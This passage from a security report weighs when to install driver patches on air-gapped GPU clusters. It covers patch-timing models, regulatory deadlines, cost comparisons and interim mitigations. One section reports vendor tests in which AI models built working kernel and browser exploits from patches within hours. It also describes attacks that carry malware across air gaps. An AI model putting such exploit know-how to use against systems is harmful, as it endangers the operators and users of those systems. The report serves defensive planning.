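Isolation stops the most common attacks. Automated scanners can't find the cluster, criminals can't try stolen passwords against it from abroad, and malware inside can't download more tools. In TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough*, an ESET researcher says breaching an air-gapped network takes much more resources than an ordinary attack. Few criminals would make that effort when so many connected servers are available.

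Isolation also makes an intruder slower and malware harder to direct. About half of the malware in ESET's study could only send information out, so the attackers had no way to give it new instructions. Most of the rest accepted just a few commands. An attacker on a connected server can explore and retry after a mistake within seconds, but across an air gap each attempt may have to wait until somebody next carries a drive.

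Stealing data is harder for the same reason. If a cluster receives files over a one-way link and nothing leaves on media, stolen data has no ordinary way out. Few sites are that strict, because people need to take out trained models, logs and support bundles, any of which could carry hidden data. An insider with permission to remove files doesn't even need to hide the stolen data.

Isolation protects much less against sabotage than against theft. Once inside, malware can delete checkpoints or quietly corrupt a training run without contacting its author, and the TSMC worm stopped factories without stealing anything. A site that isolated its cluster to keep a model secret may therefore have very little protection against sabotage.

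A site can also block some routes of attack without installing a patch. Researchers can store model weights in a format that holds only numbers, and staff can convert outside checkpoints to it on a separate machine. ESET (2021) recommends cleaning each USB drive before use, disabling unneeded ports and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. None of these measures helps against a hostile user who already has an account.

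The case for leaving a GPU driver unpatched is strongest on a small cluster where every user is an administrator and all the models and software come from within the team. Exploiting CVE-2026-24187 would give those users nothing they don't already have. The team that wrote to NVIDIA's forum didn't say who uses its 11 servers. If analysts throughout the financial company can submit jobs to the eight unpatched servers, or load models from the internet, the flaw is as easy to exploit there as on a connected server.

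## Deciding how soon to install a fix

A site that accepts that an attack is possible still has to decide when to install the fix. Waiting leaves the flaw open. Installing the fix at once may introduce a faulty driver, always takes up computing time, and uses an import channel that can also carry hostile files.

### The patch-timing model

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated this choice as a comparison of two curves. The risk that a patch is faulty falls with time, because other users install it and report problems. The risk of a break-in through the unpatched flaw rises as attack tools spread. Each risk is multiplied by its cost:

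Cost of patching on day t = P_fault(t) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing

Cost of not patching by day t = P_breach(t) × cost of recovering from a break-in

Their rule is to install on the first day when patching costs no more than not patching. If installing costs almost nothing, and a break-in costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to P_fault(t) ≤ C × P_breach(t).

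To estimate how quickly faults in patches come to light, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the 20 faults came to light within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500. When the researchers plotted how many problems vendors had resolved by each day, the curve bent at about 10 and 30 days, and they recommended patching at one of those points.

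The two numbers come from the fault data alone, because reports of break-ins were too incomplete for Beattie and colleagues to draw a usable attack curve. They left administrators to estimate the risk of attack for their own sites, and acknowledged that the bends might be accidents of a small sample.

The rule can also pick the wrong day. If the attack risk is the chance of a break-in by a given day, the total risk is lowest when the attack risk rises as fast as the fault risk falls. Beattie and colleagues state that it is lowest where the two curves cross, which can be a different day. Suppose the fault risk starts at 18% and halves every 17.5 days, the attack risk grows by one percentage point a day, and both kinds of damage cost the same. The curves cross on about day 11, when the two risks add up to 23%. Installing on day 0 carries only the 18% fault risk, so it is better not to wait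 as the rule recommends. If the attack risk grows a tenth as fast, the curves cross on day 39, but the best day is about day 50.

### What changes in an isolated cluster

Handling time at an isolated site provides some of the wait before installing a fix. If handling takes 14 days, every driver is at least that old when it reaches the servers, and other users may already have found its worst faults. Someone outside has to keep reading their reports until installation day. Waiting helps only because others patch first, as Beattie and colleagues point out in a footnote. A fault missed during the wait also takes more work to repair inside, since a corrected driver needs another transfer.

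Installing a fix on a GPU cluster takes substantial effort, so the shortened rule doesn't apply. The attack curve also differs. Beattie and colleagues considered attackers who scan the whole internet, and they cite an experiment in which an unpatched Linux machine could survive for as little as a few days. Scanners can't reach an isolated cluster, so the risk there may stay flat for months, then jump when someone inside obtains a working exploit (a program that carries out the attack).

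The model should also include a third cost, the chance that the transfer brings in a compromised file multiplied by the cost of a break-in. Waiting reduces this risk only a little, by giving others time to discover a tampered release. A valid signature reduces it for the files that have one, but does not protect against an infected drive or scanning workstation. The risk comes with each transfer rather than each patch, so a driver adds very little if it travels with datasets that the site would have imported anyway. A site that opens its channel only for updates should count the full cost.

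### How quickly attacks follow a fix

Google's security researchers track the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative average means many attacks began before the patch came out, and no patching schedule could have prevented those.

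The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and as far as anyone knows, most flaws are never exploited. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 puts the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited at 0.8% in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

A more useful guide for choosing a date is how long it takes to write an exploit once the fix is public. An expert used to need days or weeks to work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the work AI models can now do.

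One of Anthropic's tests is a close match for GPU drivers. It used 21 Windows kernel flaws that, like many NVIDIA driver flaws, let a user with few rights take control of the machine. The models got the old and new program files, a reconstruction of the old code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's public notice. They worked on a live Windows server without internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight into complete exploits at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The other models produced no complete exploits, although Claude Opus 4.8 came close.

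Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14, so a site shouldn't postpone a fix just because the vendor rates exploitation as unlikely.

In a second test, on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the same model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Anthropic sells these models and ran the tests itself, with the safeguards off, but other reports describe similar results. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who used AI to write an exploit from a patch for the web framework React. *FORGE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, reproduced 51% of 841 published flaws at $2.77 each, though reproducing a flaw can be much easier than building a full attack. A security firm quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's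 patch playbook* (2026) saw a real attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after disclosure.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test GPU drivers. NVIDIA's open-source kernel modules should make it easier to compare a fixed driver with the previous version, but each release also contains many unrelated changes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview wrote Linux exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It seems prudent to assume that a capable attacker can have an exploit for a driver flaw within days of the fixed driver's release, and that release may come weeks before the security bulletin.

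Neither a monthly nor a quarterly patch cycle can beat that. Connected companies can't either. Their median time to patch critical flaws was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Axios. An isolated cluster's remaining protection is the difficulty of getting an exploit inside, but a user who can import a Python package can probably import an exploit. Writing an exploit also used to require rare skill, but that obstacle is disappearing. Kutscher nevertheless attributes most successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organizational failures, not to AI.

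### What the rules require and allow

The North American grid standard NERC CIP-007 sets the best-known fixed cycle. Operators must evaluate new patches at least every 35 days (Texas RE, *Security Patch Management*, 2026). Within another 35 days, they must install each applicable patch or create or revise a dated mitigation plan. A patch released just after one evaluation can therefore wait 70 days before the operator has to install it or plan for it. Monthly imports with 14 days of handling take at most 44 days, which is within that limit. Quarterly imports can take 104 days, so a site that followed this rule would often need a mitigation plan.

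According to Texas RE, the plan has to list the actions that will reduce the risk and give a timeframe, not simply postpone the work. An auditor quoted by Alrich (2017) expected operators to document when and how they would address the flaw. A commentator on Energy Central objects that the rule applies regardless of how dangerous each flaw is, so operators may spend time on patches that remove almost no risk.

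The other industrial and general standards leave the dates to the operator. *IEC TR 62443-2-3* (2015), a technical report on patching industrial control systems, describes how suppliers should test patches and tell owners which ones are compatible. Owners can hold back an unsuitable patch, but should record the decision and protect the system in other ways. *NIST SP 800-82* (revision 3, 2023), the US guide to industrial security, recommends testing patches before installation, installing them during planned outages, and adding other protections when a patch has to wait.

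*NIST SP 800-40* (revision 4, 2022) applies to ordinary IT and probably suits GPU clusters best. It recommends that organizations prepare in advance for routine patching, emergency patching, emergency measures when no patch is ready, and equipment that can't be patched. It suggests isolation as one protection for unpatchable equipment, but an isolated cluster that can still be patched doesn't belong in that group.

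US civilian agencies have actual deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, gives 7 December 2026 as the date from which agencies must follow the timelines in CISA's directive of June 2026. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), AI is one of the stated reasons for the change, because it may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Combining the rows of CERT/CC's table gives:

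| Have attackers used the flaw? | Can they automate the attack? | Control gained | Server reachable from public networks | Server not reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intrusion | 14 days |
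| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intrusion | 3 days, plus a check for intrusion |

"Used" means the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. An agency can leave CVE-2026-24187 unpatched on an isolated server until the server's next upgrade, but the limit would become 14 days if CISA added the flaw to the catalogue. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence against it. Under that assumption, the same flaw would have a 60-day limit from the start.

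On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) that agencies had only until that Thursday to act. Deadlines this short should still be rare. CISA found that 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* explains that an agency that would have severe difficulty installing a patch can contact CISA about its case. Cloud providers have more freedom under FedRAMP, which lets them reduce a flaw's danger until attackers can no longer automate exploiting it or reach it from the internet. The CISA directive doesn't cover national security systems, so it probably doesn't apply to many of the government's isolated clusters.

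None of these rules gives a satisfactory date for installing a driver fix on an isolated GPU cluster, so a site has to work out its own schedule. NERC's cycle is the same regardless of severity, and CISA's table doesn't account for untrusted users.

### Monthly or quarterly updates for 1,000 servers

The choice between monthly and quarterly driver updates depends on how much computing time each one costs and how long it leaves flaws open. This example measures the cost in node-hours, where one node-hour is one server out of use for an hour. It rests on these assumptions:

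- The 1,000 servers are identical, use one driver branch and run jobs around the clock.
- NVIDIA publishes a driver bulletin every 108 days, the recent average, and each one contains fixes that the site needs.
- The fixed driver comes out 21 days before the bulletin, as in May 2026. The gap was about a week in July 2025, so this is towards the long end.
- Releases fall at random times between imports. Handling takes 14 days and ends as the maintenance window opens.
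- Each imported driver runs on one test server for three days, which costs 72 node-hours.
- Users save their work and stop before the window. Every server then loses 1.5 hours: one for installing, rebooting and testing, and half an hour for restarting jobs and repeating lost work.
- Staff update all the servers in the same window, and no update fails. Firmware and containers are left out.

One full update costs 1,000 × 1.5 + 72 = 1,572 node-hours. The average wait from the driver's release follows the earlier batching formula.

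| Schedule | Full updates a year | Node-hours lost a year | Mean days exposed after the driver's release | Mean days exposed after the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 12 | 18,864 | 29 | 9 |
| Every quarter | 4 | 6,288 | 59 | 38 |
| Monthly import, but install only after a driver bulletin | 3.4 | About 5,900 | 36 | 15 |

Monthly updates use three times as many node-hours as quarterly ones, but still only 0.2% of the cluster's 8.76 million a year. They shorten exposure by 30 days per fix, or about 101 days a year. An attack that put the whole cluster out of use for two weeks would lose it 336,000 node-hours. The 12,576 extra node-hours for monthly updates are therefore justified if the chance of such an attack during those 101 days is at least 3.7%, though few sites could estimate that chance with confidence.

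Under the third schedule, the site doesn't need the estimate. It imports and tests a driver every month, but interrupts all the servers only in the first maintenance window after NVIDIA announces driver flaws. This uses slightly fewer node-hours than fixed quarterly updates and cuts the average exposure by 23 days. A quarterly site that skipped unneeded rounds would also save some node-hours, but it would still leave each flaw unpatched for about two months.

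The risk of faulty drivers is another reason not to update every month without a specific need. If the 18% fault rate from 2002 applied to GPU drivers, and other users found just under half the faults during the 14 days of handling, about 10% of installed drivers would have an undiscovered fault. Twelve full updates a year would then bring in about 1.2 faulty drivers, and 3.4 updates would bring in about 0.3. The test server should catch some of them. These figures are rough because the fault rate is old and comes from other products.

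Monthly imports require eight more transfers a year than quarterly ones. Assuming a compromised transfer would do as much damage as an exploited flaw, the third schedule lowers overall risk only if one extra transfer adds less risk than about 10 days of exposure. That seems likely for a signed driver on a dedicated drive, but less likely at a site whose staff use the same drive for everything.

The result depends most on how jobs stop. If each update leaves servers idle for six extra hours while jobs finish, monthly updates take about 91,000 node-hours a year, or 1% of capacity, and quarterly updates take about 30,000. A site whose users don't save checkpoints would gain more from getting them to do so than from changing how often it installs updates.

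### An emergency route

Some flaws shouldn't wait for the next monthly window. A sensible trigger is a flaw that lets one ordinary job take over a server, if the cluster runs jobs or software that its administrators don't fully trust. An entry in CISA's catalogue or a public exploit should trigger the same route. It could run as follows:

| Time after the bulletin | Action |
|---|---|
| First day | The person watching the bulletins alerts the site, which pauses jobs from its least trusted users |
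| Second day | Staff download, verify, scan and carry in only the driver set that the servers need |
| Third day | One server of each type runs the new driver and a test job |
| Fourth and fifth days | The remaining servers get the driver, beginning with those that several users share |

If the last monthly import already contained the fixed driver, staff can skip the second day's work. This could often happen because of the gap between a driver's release and its bulletin. In the May 2026 case, an emergency update completed five days after the bulletin would still have come 26 days after the driver's release. That delay makes a short test less risky, because other users have had nearly four weeks to find the driver's faults.

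Many driver flaws allow this kind of attack, so most driver bulletins would probably trigger the route on a shared cluster. The site would in effect update after every driver bulletin and use the monthly window for other software. It would still make about 3.4 full updates a year, but would lose more work by stopping jobs at short notice. A cluster that runs a single trusted training job can reasonably wait for the monthly window.

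The site should decide in advance who can approve an emergency transfer, including at weekends. If three committees have to meet first, the five days become several weeks.

### Protecting the servers in the meantime

Until the fix is running, a site can let fewer people and programs reach the flaw. On Linux, programs reach the GPU driver through device files such as `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidiactl`. Administrators can limit these files to members of one group, and Slurm can hide them from jobs that haven't requested a GPU. This keeps login sessions and CPU-only jobs away from the driver. It can't stop a hostile GPU job, because GPU jobs need those files. Running the job in a container doesn't stop it either, because containers use the host's kernel driver.

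Slurm can limit the damage from an attack by reserving a whole server for one user at a time, so an attacker who takes over the server finds nobody else's jobs in memory. Rebooting and clearing local disks between users removes most of what an attacker might leave behind, but not altered device firmware. On an eight-GPU server, a job that needs one GPU leaves the other seven idle. The separation fails if a server's administrator account can read everyone's shared files, or if the attacker copies the cluster's shared MUNGE key.

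A stronger barrier is to run each job in a virtual machine with direct access to its own GPUs. The flawed driver then runs inside the virtual machine, and an attacker who exploits it controls that machine rather than the host. Few sites could make this change within days, and a second flaw in the virtualization software or GPU firmware could still let the attacker reach the host.

For flaws in management controllers, the first measure is to block access to their network ports from all but one or two administrators' machines. Sites can also turn off older remote-control protocols they don't use. But a controller usually has an internal connection to its own server, so someone who has taken over the operating system may reach the controller without the network. Administrators should disable that connection where the server maker allows it. They may need to re-enable it, or reopen the network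 ports, to install the corrected firmware.

Monitoring can reveal attempted attacks that these measures don't block. Failed attacks on a kernel driver often crash it, so repeated driver errors from one user's jobs are worth investigating. However, ordinary bugs and failing GPUs cause similar errors, and a successful attack may cause none.
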